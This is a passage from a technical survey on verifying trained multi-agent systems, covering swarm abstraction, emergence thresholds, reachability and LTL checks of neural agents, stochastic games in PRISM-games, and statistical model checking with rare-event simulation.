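The 2019 method covers one kind of agent. Lomuscio and Pirovano (2022), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, extend it to several. Their tool is built on PRISM. These are some of the models from the two papers:

| Model | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, one kind of robot, any number | 277,593 | 48 s to build |
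| Foraging, two kinds of robot, any number of each | 766,977 | 255 s to build |
| Sending 14 messages in 45 rounds despite jamming, any number of agents | 1,076,098 | 43 s to build, 251 s to check |
| Robots with noisy sensors, fixed team | 15,676,417 | 190 s to build, 770 s to check |

The jamming study gives the most useful guarantee. Some agents send messages over four channels while others try to jam the channels. A message gets through with probability 0.8 on a clear channel and 0.3 on a jammed one, and the receiver accepts at most one message per round. For six messages and 45 rounds, the probability that at least one message never arrives is at most 0.0026, regardless of the number of transmitters and jammers. With 25 rounds, the bound is 0.1935.

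A hand calculation gives the same figures. If there is one attempt per round on a jammed channel, the probability of fewer than six successes in 25 rounds is 0.1935. A single transmitter facing many jammers should come close to this worst case, so the bound is probably tight.

The foraging results are weaker. In the 2019 study, robots leave a nest, search for food and bring it back. The tool proved that the probability of delivering two units of food in fewer than six steps is at most 0.5 for any number of robots. Only one robot moves in each step, so this limits what the swarm can achieve in a given number of individual moves, not in a given time. Designers would also usually want a lower limit on success, and this is an upper limit. It may be far too high, because the abstract model can deliver the same food twice. After one robot deposits its food, the scheduler can choose an outcome in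 which another robot is still there carrying some.

In the sensor study, some robots have sensors that can be wrong by up to two units, and they signal the others to stop when their readings put them at the target. The abstract model gave a probability of 1 that a robot without a sensor stops outside the target. This is realistic for a large swarm, because each robot with a sensor has a one-in-five chance of stopping one unit too early. The swarm becomes less reliable as it gains more of these robots, since the chance that at least one of n sends a false signal is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or about 0.79 for seven.

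The 2022 procedure also has a gap when a property names a particular agent. The abstract model covers teams that have at least one agent of every kind beyond those named in the property. The tool separately checks teams with at most one extra agent of each kind. Neither check covers a team with no extra agents of one kind and many of another. This gap doesn't affect the foraging and jamming results, because their properties name no particular agents.

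### Properties that need a large team

Some properties hold only when a swarm is big enough. A property is emergent if there is a number t, called an emergence threshold, such that every swarm of at least t agents has the property. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) formalised this idea for swarms without probabilities in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, and Lomuscio and Pirovano (2018) extended it to probabilistic swarms in *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*.

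In the 2018 model, all agents act at once. Each agent can react to which actions the team took, but not to how many agents took them. The properties have a time limit, such as "every cell is visited within k steps with probability at least x". With enough agents, any action that could happen almost certainly does, so in the abstract model, every possible action occurs at every step. Let y be the probability of success in the abstract model. The property is emergent if y is above x and not emergent if y is below x. If they are equal, the tool checks the smallest team. Unlike counter abstraction, this procedure always gives an answer.

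To find a threshold, the tool looks for a team size M at which

y × (probability that M agents between them follow every possible path) > x.

Suppose each robot picks one of two corridors at random, and both corridors must be inspected with probability at least 0.95. In the abstract model, at least one robot always picks each corridor, so y = 1. With M robots, the probability that both are inspected is 1 − 2/2ᴹ, which first exceeds 0.95 at M = 6.

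Lomuscio and Pirovano applied this to robots that explore a grid whose edges wrap around. All the robots start in the same cell, and each repeatedly moves to the least-visited neighbouring cell, breaking ties at random.

| Grid | Time limit (model steps) | Threshold for 50% | Threshold for 99% | Time to find a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 7 | 20 | 51 | 2.3 s |
| 5 × 5 | 13 | 85 | 183 | 81 s |
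| 10 × 10 | 31 | not found | not found | timed out |

Each move takes three model steps, so these limits are just long enough for a robot to reach the farthest cell. For the 10 × 10 grid, the tool showed in 3.9 seconds that covering the grid with probability at least 0.25 is emergent, but it could not find a threshold because it has to list every path.

The thresholds are safe but can be much higher than necessary. On the 3 × 3 grid, a robot has eight equally likely two-move paths, and a team needs at least 51 robots to follow all eight with probability above 0.99. But two of these paths lead to each diagonal cell, and the team needs to follow only one of them. M robots miss any given cell other than the start with probability at most about (3/4)ᴹ, and summing over the eight cells gives a failure probability below 0.01 for 24 robots.

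### Agents that share a trained network

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends the approach to agents with a neural network. The network turns what an agent observes into a percept, and hand-written rules determine which actions the percept allows. As in the 2018 model, all agents act at once and can react only to which actions occurred. The model has no probabilities, so a property concerns what can or must happen within a time limit.

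The abstract model contains the named agents and a "zero-one agent", which stands for any number of others by recording the set of local states they occupy. Every team's behaviour appears in this model. Because of the time limit, some large enough team can also do everything that the abstract model does within that limit. A violation in the abstract model therefore means that some real team violates the property too.

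The experiment uses a game in which a colony needs a guard. Each agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. Guarding reduces an agent's health by 2 points and resting restores 1, but if nobody guards, every agent loses 3. Four agents learned the game with a shared network that has two hidden layers of four neurons. The network's only input is the agent's own health, and its output determines whether the agent volunteers. A volunteer may then guard or rest.

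Kouvaros and colleagues first asked whether any two agents can both be alive after a given number of steps. After two steps, they can in every team. After three, four or five steps, they cannot in a team of two but can in every team of three or more, so three is an emergence threshold. For five steps, the checks of two and three agents took 61 and 133 seconds and settled the question for all team sizes. A direct check of six agents did not finish within an hour.

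They also asked whether the named agents always survive, whatever the volunteers choose. This guarantee fails after one step, because all the agents may rest and lose all 3 of their points. The result doesn't depend on the network, since every agent starts out as a volunteer. Two-agent teams also fail after three steps because of the rules of the game, whatever the network does. The network matters for the positive results, which require agents to volunteer at the right times. But health has only five possible values, so a table with five entries could replace the network.

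### How far this reaches

A proof for every team size would be valuable for trained agents because their behaviour often changes when the team grows, as it did for the racing drones that met more opponents than in training. Such a proof requires that the agents use copies of a single network with fixed weights, and that the network can run in a team of any size. A network whose input lists every teammate's position usually can't, because the list has a fixed length.

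The number of local states is the main obstacle. Both kinds of abstraction record which local states are occupied, and k local states form 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty sets. A robot at the crossing has 7 such sets, but a drone on a 20 × 20 grid has about 2⁴⁰⁰, even if its local state is only its position. A tool may never reach most of these sets, but Lomuscio and Pirovano still expect their method to become intractable for larger systems.

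The guarding game covers what can or must happen but not how likely it is, and the swarm studies include probabilities but no networks. For a small policy, a tool could combine the two by querying the network once for every possible input and storing the action probabilities in a table. The table would serve as the agent template for counter abstraction. A crossing robot that sees only its own state and whether the crossing is free would need at most six entries.

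*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers verifying systems of several neural agents with memory, including their properties without a time limit. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) studies parameterised systems.

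## What if the agents have continuous states, memory or opponents who adapt?

Tools can handle continuous states, memory and adaptive opponents, but so far only with small networks and few agents. When states are continuous, a tool tracks whole regions of them at once. When agents have memory, it turns their networks into equations and inequalities for a solver. When opponents adapt, it solves a game in which their choices are not fixed in advance.

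### Regions instead of single states

A tool can't list the states of a robot whose position is a real number, because there are infinitely many. Rounding makes the list finite but very long. If two robots share a square floor ten metres across and the tool rounds to the nearest centimetre, each robot has a million positions and the pair has a trillion, before counting speeds. Rounding can also hide failures, because a robot's network may output "left" at one point in a grid cell and "right" at another. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, note that the boundaries between a network's outputs are typically irregular and may not line up with a grid.

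Reachability analysis follows a region instead. Let g(x) be the state one step after x when the trained policies choose the actions. The tool starts with a region X₀ containing every possible starting state. It then computes a region X₁ that must contain g(x) for every x in X₀, then X₂ from X₁, and so on. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), computing the exact regions is generally intractable for neural controllers, so tools use simple shapes, such as boxes, that are somewhat too large. This over-approximation is sound, so if no region contains a collision state, no run collides within the computed steps.

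The excess can build up from step to step. Suppose a system's states rotate by 45 degrees around a point in each step, and the tool stores only upright squares. If the states start in an upright square with sides of length 1, the tool needs a square with sides of about 1.41 to contain them after one step. After ten steps, the tool's square has sides of length 32, although the true region has not grown. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early tools for neural controllers often suffered from large over-approximation errors.

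Larger networks make the regions looser too. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for verification at hundreds of neurons. To use a planner with millions of neurons, the paper adds a small controller that follows the planner's proposed path, and verifies the controller.

### Working backwards from a collision

Forward regions work badly for agents that avoid each other. Dong and colleagues tried them on a robot that steered around a stationary robot, passing it on one side in some runs and on the other side in the rest. The regions were convex, so a region that contained both routes also contained the space between them, where the stationary robot stood. The analysis therefore could not prove safety, although the robots never collided in simulation.

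Their own method, ReBAR, starts from the collision and works backwards. It describes a pair of robots by their relative position, because a collision could happen anywhere on the floor:

1. Define the collision region, which contains all relative positions at which the robots are too close.
2. Choose a direction. Find the farthest relative position in that direction from which the two networks would steer the robots into the collision region in the next step.
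3. Repeat this for several directions. The results bound a polygon that contains every relative position one step away from a collision.
4. Check whether the polygon lies inside the collision region.

If it does, two robots that aren't already colliding are outside the polygon, so they won't collide in the next step. The same argument applies to every later step, so a single step backwards is enough to prove that they will never collide.

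The proof assumes that the robots' motion follows known linear equations, that their networks have no memory and use ReLU neurons (which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise), and that sensor errors stay within a fixed limit. The robots must also stay in the area the check covered.

Time moves in whole steps, so the verification can miss a collision that happens between steps. In the main test, each robot can move up to 1 unit in each direction per step, and the robots collide if their centres are less than 1 unit apart. One robot could go from 1.1 units to the right of the other to 1.1 units above it in a single step. If they move in straight lines, they come within 0.78 units of each other on the way, but neither their starting nor their final positions count as a collision.

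For a larger team, ReBAR checks each pair of robots and lets the others be anywhere in the area, so, unlike the drone study, it needs no fitted model of them. But a check can fail because of an arrangement the real team never reaches.

ReBAR proved few of the tested systems safe. It proved that the robot steering around a stationary one never hits it. In the main test, two robots had learned to imitate an established collision-avoidance algorithm. ReBAR analysed them in 11 seconds but could not prove them safe, because some relative positions where their routes cross can lead to a collision. Another test covered teams of up to ten robots and took 201 to 322 seconds per pair, or about four hours for all 45 pairs in the largest team, one after another. These robots had not learned to avoid each other, and the analysis found unsafe positions, so this test measures only the method's running time.

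When the proof fails, the polygon can still be used to warn of collisions while the robots run. Checking each pair takes about 1.5 milliseconds and shows whether the two robots could collide in the next step. To give an earlier warning, ReBAR uses the polygon as the new target and goes back another step. Each new target includes the excess from the previous one, so the polygons can become looser the further back they go. Dong and colleagues went back five steps but did not report how much looser the polygons became.

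### Turning memory into constraints

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* describes a method for verifying teams of recurrent networks, whose memory is called the hidden state. Requirements are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes individual runs with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A property holds only if every run satisfies it, however the environment behaves. Because the model has no probabilities, the method can determine whether a team can fail but not how often.

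The method works for networks and environments made of linear pieces. For example, a ReLU neuron with input x and output y follows one straight line when x is negative and another when x is positive. Four inequalities describe this exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ Mδ, y ≤ x + M(1 − δ)

Here δ is a switch that must be 0 or 1, and M is a constant larger than any possible value of |x|. The inequalities force y to equal x when δ is 1 and to equal 0 when δ is 0.

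The tool writes these constraints for every neuron and adds similar ones for the environment. It makes one copy of the constraints for each time step and connects the hidden state in each copy to the hidden state in the next. A solver then searches for a run that breaks the property. If there is none, the property holds up to the last of these steps.

The tool never lists the joint states, so the number of constraints grows only in proportion to the number of agents and steps. But the explosion can return in the solver's search. If four agents have 16 neurons each, there are 64 switches per step, or 576 over nine steps, with 2⁵⁷⁶ possible settings. A solver can rule out many settings at once, but the worst case remains exponential.

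A faster method computes only a lower and an upper bound for each number and passes these bounds from step to step. The paper gives an example of how loose they can become. A small network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 updates its memory z by the rule

new z = max(0, max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, x₁ + x₂) + old z).

The first inner term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 in each step. But both terms depend on the same inputs, and the second is never smaller than the first, so z stays at 0 if it starts there. The bounds can still speed up the exact search. For example, if they show that a neuron's input is never negative, the solver doesn't need a switch for that neuron.

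### Properties without a time limit

No algorithm can settle every LTL property of these systems over unlimited time. The tool instead looks for finite evidence:

| Property | Evidence that it holds | Evidence that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The system is always safe | A set of safe states that contains every starting state and that no run can leave (an invariant) | A run that reaches an unsafe state within k steps |
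| The system eventually reaches its goal | Every run reaches the goal within k steps | A run that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal (a lasso), or an invariant that excludes the goal |

If the tool finds no such evidence within its search limit, it answers "unknown".

The published lasso search is wrong to report a lasso whenever some state is reachable at two different times, because different runs may reach it at those times. Suppose a system starts in A or B and always moves from A to B to C to the goal. It can be in B at the start or one step later, so the algorithm reports a lasso even though every run reaches the goal. A correct search should report a lasso only if a single run visits the same state twice.

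All the tests of whether a property holds forever had one agent. The tool proved in 5 to 12 seconds that a network with two layers of 16 neurons keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever. For a network with one layer of 32 neurons, it found an invariant for the strictest limit on the pole's angle in 41 seconds, but timed out after 10,000 seconds on a looser limit. The proof for the strictest limit already implies the looser one. The real equations of motion are nonlinear, so these proofs apply to a piecewise linear approximation.

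Checking ten steps of a simulated moon landing with one agent took between 396 and 553 seconds. The paper reports a roughly tenfold speed-up over the previous best method for longer time limits, but its figures for ten steps show a speed-up of three to four times.

The team tests had two or four agents, each with two layers of eight neurons, and time limits of up to nine steps. The agents were supposed to spread out over landmarks. One property required the first agent to reach a landmark and stay there, and the other required it to keep coming back to one. Neither property covered collisions. According to the printed formulas, the teams satisfied the first property but not the second. This is impossible, because any run that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The surrounding text suggests that the formulas were swapped, in which case the agent keeps coming back but doesn't always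 stay.

### Why an adaptive opponent calls for a game

Reachability analysis and LTL verification both treat the policies as fixed, so their results don't cover an opponent who changes its behaviour. Suppose a courier robot must pass through one of two doors while an opponent blocks one. The robot and the opponent choose at the same moment, and during training the opponent always blocked the left door.

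| Courier's policy | Success against the trained opponent | Success against an opponent who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the right door | 1 | 0 |
| Choose a door at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A check with the trained opponent would favour the first policy, which an adaptive opponent can always defeat.

If only the opponent's choices are not fixed, the model is an MDP, and ordinary model checking gives the worst case. A stochastic game is needed when the courier's choices are not fixed either, for example to find the best guarantee any courier could achieve.

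PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, solves such games. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, describe how it works. The user divides the players into coalitions and writes a query such as

⟨⟨courier⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ F through ],

which asks for the highest probability of getting through that the courier can guarantee, whatever the other players do. If the players move simultaneously, the tool solves a small game in every state. Each combination of actions has a value based on the states it may lead to, and a linear program finds the best way to randomise. If the courier takes the right door with probability p, the program is

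maximise v, subject to v ≤ p and v ≤ 1 − p.

The answer is v = 1/2, at p = 1/2. In longer games, the tool solves these small games as part of value iteration.

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) extends PRISM-games to two-player games whose probabilities are known only to within a margin. The tool solved worst-case problems with over 2 million states and 10 million transitions within a two-hour limit. Running time appeared to depend more on the number of actions per player than on the number of states.

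This is a problem for large teams. A coalition of ten robots with five moves each has 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, joint actions, and the linear program has to cover them in every state where all ten can move. Decision diagrams might not help. Parker notes that they work for turn-based games, but that it is unclear how to adapt them to simultaneous moves.

### Worst-case and equilibrium guarantees

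A worst-case guarantee can be too pessimistic when the other agents aren't enemies. At the crossing, neither robot can guarantee getting across, because its partner might park there forever.

Equilibrium analysis instead gives each player its own goal. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own policy. If each crossing robot's goal is to get across without a collision, a randomising robot and a deferring one form an equilibrium, because both succeed with probability 1. Two randomising robots don't, because each succeeds with probability 2/3 and could raise this to 1 by deferring.

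An equilibrium guarantee holds only if the other agents follow the same equilibrium. The crossing has one equilibrium in which robot 1 defers and another in which robot 2 defers. If each robot follows the equilibrium in which it defers, both wait forever.

A tool can check whether trained policies form an equilibrium by fixing every agent's policy except one and computing how much the remaining agent could gain by switching to its best alternative. It repeats this for every agent. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) studies how to verify equilibria in games of limited length.

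PRISM-games mainly computes new equilibria, and it can look for the one with the highest total payoff or the most equal payoffs. It can also let the players coordinate through a shared random signal, which gives a correlated equilibrium. Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate this with three cars at an intersection, where car 2's path crosses the other two cars' paths. A car gets 5 points for going safely and −5 for yielding while another car goes. If all three yield, each gets −10. A car that crashes loses 100 or 1,000 points, depending on who had the right of way.

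| Equilibrium | What the cars do | Payoffs of cars 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Car 2 yields and the others go | 5, −5, 5 |
| Most equal, with a shared signal | A coin decides whether car 2 goes or the other two do | 0, 0, 0 |
| Most equal, without a signal | Car 1 yields, and the others usually yield | −9.3, −9.9, −9.3 |

An equilibrium can be unsafe. In the last row, car 2 goes with probability 0.136 and car 3 with probability 0.015. They choose independently, so they crash with probability about 0.002.

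The worst-case guarantee is very different from the equilibrium payoff. Car 1 gets 5 points in the first row, but −1,000 if car 2 also goes. If car 1 prepares for any behaviour by the others, the best average payoff it can guarantee is about −9.9.

The result also depends on knowing what the other drivers want. Suppose car 2's driver is reckless and loses only 4.5 points when all three cars go. In the first row, car 2 would then do better by going than by yielding, so that row is no longer an equilibrium. The Nash equilibrium with the highest total is now the one in which car 2 goes and the others yield.

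Equilibria also take more computation to find. In the 2026 experiments, the largest equilibrium problems solved within two hours had 0.4 million states and 1.3 million transitions. With more than two players, finding a Nash equilibrium requires nonlinear optimisation. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report results for up to four users who share a communication channel.

### Games in which networks perceive

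PRISM-games needs a finite model, but cars and aircraft move continuously and may use neural networks to interpret what they see. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) combines finite and continuous parts in one model. A neural network sorts each continuous situation into one of finitely many categories, called percepts. The agent's percept and a finite local state determine which actions are available, and the method computes a strategy for choosing among them.

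A classifier with ReLU neurons divides the space into regions with flat sides, and all points in a region have the same percept. The tool splits these regions further until all points in a region lead to the same next regions and have the same rewards. It then needs only one value per region. The regions follow the network's boundaries, unlike the cells of a grid.

In the test, two cars looked for parking spaces in a square area. The computation settled after 46 rounds and took 3,825 seconds, or just over an hour. The perception model was a simple linear classifier, and both cars could see the whole state.

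The objective was a discounted reward, in which later events count for less, so in one situation where a crash was unavoidable, the computed strategy delayed it. Under a requirement such as "with probability at least 99%, the cars never collide", a later crash would be no better than an earlier one.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues also describe a game between two aircraft whose neural networks advise the pilots to climb or descend. When both pilots aimed for a safe distance, they reached it sooner with equilibrium strategies than a worst-case analysis would suggest. In a version that also rewarded saving fuel and keeping the pilots' trust in the system, one equilibrium strategy had a pilot ignore the advice at one point.

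The 2023 paper by Yan and colleagues drops the assumption that both agents see the full state. One agent sees its surroundings only through a network, while its opponent still sees the full state. The opponent can therefore work out what the first agent believes, so the tool doesn't have to model an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs.

One test used a network trained on real traffic data to predict whether a pedestrian would cross the road. The tool found safe strategies for the car in many cases, but in one case where the network detected the pedestrian's intention late, the tool could not find a strategy that was always safe. In a pursuit game, a less accurate network repeatedly got the pursuer's own position wrong, and the evader exploited these errors. Yan and colleagues say the method takes a lot of computation because the tool has to manipulate many regions.

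In all these games the tool chooses the agents' actions itself, so the results don't verify a trained network that makes the decisions.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it takes as given | What it can prove | Agents in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward reachability (Dong and colleagues) | Linear motion, fixed ReLU policies without memory, limited sensor error | No two agents ever collide at a time step | 10 for running time; 2, one of them stationary, for a full proof of safety |
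| Constraint solving (*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*) | Fixed networks, with or without memory, and an environment made of linear pieces | Every run satisfies a temporal property | 4 with a time limit; 1 without |
| PRISM-games, worst case | A finite model and one side's goal | The best result one side can guarantee against any opponent | 2 sides, with over 2 million states |
| PRISM-games, equilibrium | A finite model and every player's goal | The payoffs if all players follow the computed equilibrium | 2 players with 0.4 million states; up to 4 in a smaller study |
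| Neuro-symbolic games (Yan and colleagues) | A fixed perception network, finitely many actions and a known environment | An approximation of the best discounted reward one agent can guarantee | 2 |

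## How much can simulation establish?

Simulation can show that a team rarely fails under the conditions simulated, and the number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many joint states the team has. It can't show that the team never fails, because millions of runs may all miss a failure that is very rare or that happens only when another agent provokes it.

### Counting failures in random runs

Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a property holds from random runs and gives a confidence level for the result. At each step, the tool queries the agents' networks for their actions and draws the next joint state at random. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) calls this deep statistical model checking when a trained network picks the actions. The tool stores only the current joint state, so twenty robots at the crossing need twenty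 entries in memory instead of 3.5 billion.

Each run either fails or doesn't, like the toss of a biased coin. The probability of seeing a given number of failures in n independent runs therefore depends only on n and the failure probability p, regardless of the model's size.

If a team's failure probability is 1% or more per run, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is at most 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. A set of 299 runs without a failure therefore supports the claim that the failure probability is below 1%, at 95% confidence. For a small limit p, the number of runs needed is about 3/p, so supporting a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. The 95% means that this test would pass a team with a 1% failure probability at most one time in twenty, not that this particular team has a 95% chance of being safe.

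Estimating p takes a different calculation. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share of failures differs from p by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). For this to be at most δ, the number of runs must satisfy

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires 18,445 runs. Halving ε takes four times as many runs. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval instead. This interval uses the exact distribution of the number of failures and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision.

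The strength of the evidence depends on the stopping rule as well as the formula. If an engineer decides in advance to do 473 runs, one failure among them still supports the claim that the failure probability is below 1%. But if the engineer plans 299 runs and extends the test to 473 only after seeing one failure, a team of agents with a failure probability of exactly 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Budde and colleagues surveyed ten tools, including PRISM, that run until they reach a chosen precision, and found that eight defaulted to methods without a proven guarantee.

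Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, use a Bayesian version that starts by treating all values of p as equally likely and updates this belief after each run. If no run fails, it reaches 95% confidence that p is below 1% after 298 runs, one fewer than before. But the procedure as printed also rejects a policy once it is 95% confident that the policy fails the requirement. With a limit of 1%, the starting belief already puts a 99% probability on p being above the limit, so it would reject every policy after one run, even if that run succeeded. The procedure needs a minimum number of runs or a different starting belief.

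### What the runs have to match

The runs must be independent, so agents can't keep learning or carry memories from one run to the next. Each agent must also be tested with its real partners. Any number of collision-free runs with a deferring robot would be no evidence about two randomising robots, which collide one time in three.

The starting conditions must match too, because the estimate is an average over them. In coordination tests by Gross and colleagues, one agent knows which landmark is the goal and tells another agent, which must go there. The researchers counted the worst 5% of results from random starting positions as failures. With separately trained networks, a search for bad starting positions raised the failure rate to 22.7%. A team that often starts in such positions would fail far more often than in the random runs. The 22.7% doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary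 use either, because the search deliberately looked for bad positions.

Finally, each run has to show whether the property holds within a finite number of steps. Two robots that defer to each other wait forever, but a run of 1,000 steps shows only that neither has entered yet. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, end a run once it has very probably entered a group of states it can never leave. Their method requires the smallest transition probability in the model. If a policy gives every action some tiny probability, an escape could be so unlikely that the tool would need extremely long runs to rule it out. Budde and colleagues add that detecting such groups means storing visited states, possibly all of them, which removes simulation's memory advantage.

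### When each run is expensive

The number of runs may not depend on the number of joint states, but the time per run depends on the agents. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, simulated a population of about 320 agents that move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. In one version, a single agent asked a language model to classify its neighbours. Twenty runs of 60 steps took about 2 seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds with it, or about 446 seconds per run. At that speed, on one machine, the calculations above would take:

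| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability below 1%, no failures seen | 299 | 37 hours |
| Failure probability known to within 0.01 (Clopper-Pearson) | 9,701 | 50 days |
| Failure probability known to within 0.01 (Hoeffding) | 18,445 | 95 days |
| Failure probability below one in a million, no failures seen | about 3 million | 42 years |

Independent runs are easy to spread over many machines, but the total computation stays the same.

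Blando and colleagues found no difference in behaviour between the two versions. This is weak evidence that the versions behave the same, because one agent in 320 directly changes the share of satisfied agents by only 0.3 percentage points, and they allowed confidence intervals up to 10 points wide. In preliminary checks, some smaller language models got stuck and never finished an answer. Excluding such runs would make a team look more reliable than it is.

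### Making rare failures common

Ordinary simulation is impractical for the rarest failures. Mid-air collisions between small US aircraft occur about once per 4 million flight hours. Supporting a claim that a system's collision rate is that low would take about 12 million simulated hours without a collision. Rare-event methods need fewer runs because they make failures more frequent in the simulation and then correct the estimated rate to account for this.

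Suppose two robots collide exactly when three sensor readings in a row are wrong, and each reading is wrong independently with probability 0.01. The collision probability is then 0.01³, or one in a million.

- **Importance sampling** changes the probabilities in the model. If each reading is wrong with probability 1/2, one run in eight ends in a collision. Each collision counts as (0.01 / 0.5)³ = 0.000008 instead of 1, so the average is still one in a million.
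- **Importance splitting** keeps the probabilities but copies promising runs. After the first wrong reading, the tool makes 100 copies of the run, and after the second it makes 100 copies of each copy that got that far. Each collision counts as 1/10,000. Starting from 10,000 runs, the tool sees about 100 collisions on average, although collisions that descend from the same run are not independent.

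Both methods can work very well. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) compares three tools' estimates of the probability that a queue overflows before it next empties. All three came close to the true value of 9.23 × 10⁻¹⁰ within a minute, and importance sampling was the most precise.

The importance-sampling tool was badly wrong about another property of the same queue, the probability of an overflow within a fixed time. The probability was 9.0 × 10⁻⁸, but after running for 30 minutes the tool reported 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, with a 95% interval whose upper end was 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. The queue has many chances to overflow before the time limit, and the tool probably sampled too few of the runs in which it overflows late. The two splitting tools both reported 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. According to *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015), the error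 of importance sampling is hard to bound unless the changed model is known to be perfect, whereas splitting has usable confidence intervals.

### Failures that give no warning

Splitting needs a score that shows how close a run is to failure. In the sensor example, the score is the number of wrong readings so far. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) calls finding a good score a well-known and difficult problem, even for systems whose possible faults are all listed in advance.

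Joint failures of trained agents are harder still to find, because testers may not know what to look for. The distance between two robots is a natural score for collisions, but it wouldn't help find a deadlock or a misread signal. Copying a run also helps only if the copies can end differently. If the policies and the environment are deterministic after the start, all copies of a run end the same way, and only a search over starting positions can find new failures.

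Gross and colleagues' warning signal, disagreement between the agents' estimates of future reward, is plausible but misses many failures. In the game with knights, wizards and zombies, 63% of failures with separately trained networks and 85% with a shared network never triggered it. In a two-agent game about spreading out over landmarks, 18% of failures with separate networks never triggered it, and another 59% triggered it only after the start.

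Another test used a genetic search, which combines and slightly changes the starting positions that gave the worst results. With a shared network, the search raised the failure rate in the spreading game from 5% to 27% for four agents and to 19% for five. With six agents, the rate was 5.2%, no better than random testing. The search controlled only the agents' positions while the landmarks changed at random, so a bad result could be due to the landmarks. A failure here means a low reward, which can have causes other than poor coordination. With two separately trained agents, for example, collisions occurred in 48% of the failed runs but also in 22% of the others.

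### Sampling what a network remembers

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use sampling in a different way. Instead of simulating whole runs, their method, RNN-ProVe, takes one situation and asks how often a recurrent network would choose a bad action there, depending on what it remembers. The difficulty is that most combinations of numbers in the network's hidden state could never arise from a real history. RNN-ProVe deals with this in four steps:

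1. During training, record which hidden states occur in each state of the environment.
2. Use these records to train a classifier that predicts whether a hidden state can occur in a given state.
3. For the situation of interest, draw random hidden states and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Give each accepted hidden state to the network, together with the current observation, and calculate the share that leads to a bad action.

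With a chosen confidence, the error in this share is at most the sum of the classifier's measured error rate, a margin for measuring that rate on limited data, and a margin for the sampling in step 4. Both margins come from Hoeffding's inequality.

The cooperative test is a box-pushing task in which two agents have to push a large box together. A violation means that an agent in front of the box doesn't push. The exact solver was compared with RNN-ProVe only on a single-agent navigation task, where a violation leads to a collision with an obstacle:

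| Task | Exact solver | RNN-ProVe, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 grid | 1.44% in 223 s | 1.42% ± 1.0 points in 0.03 s |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 grid | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% ± 1.05 points in 0.02 s |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 grid | no result in 45 minutes | 0.79% ± 2.61 points in 0.02 s |
| Box-pushing, 10 × 10 grid | not tested | 1.18% ± 1.76 points in 0.02 s |
| Box-pushing, 20 × 20 grid | not tested | 1.73% ± 2.12 points in 0.05 s |

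The classifier makes a large difference. Without it, sampling on the 4 × 4 grid gave 23.87%, because most of the hidden states were impossible. But only the 4 × 4 result tests the classifier, because on the 8 × 8 grid the solver relied on it too.

In both box-pushing tests the possible error is larger than the estimate, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to more than twice the reported figure. Marzari and Marchesini say that existing solvers can't handle the team task. Their team check splits into one check per agent, so a solver could in principle do each separately, but it would probably time out, because the solver had already timed out on a network with 12 memory units and the box-pushing networks have 16 and 32.

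The percentages are shares of hidden states, not of runs. Each hidden state counts equally, however often it occurs, so 1% of them could cause failures in most runs or in hardly any. The team figure is the share for the worse of the two agents, which matches the definition of a team violation as one agent breaking its own rule. It doesn't measure how often at least one of them fails to push.

The guarantee is formally stated for bad hidden states as a share of all hidden states, but the method calculates their share of the accepted ones. On the 4 × 4 grid the classifier accepted about 13% of the samples, so the two shares differ by a factor of about eight. The reported figures therefore make sense only as shares of the accepted hidden states. The classifier may also reject hidden states that would arise only with a new partner, because it learns from training histories.

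### Choices that nobody has fixed

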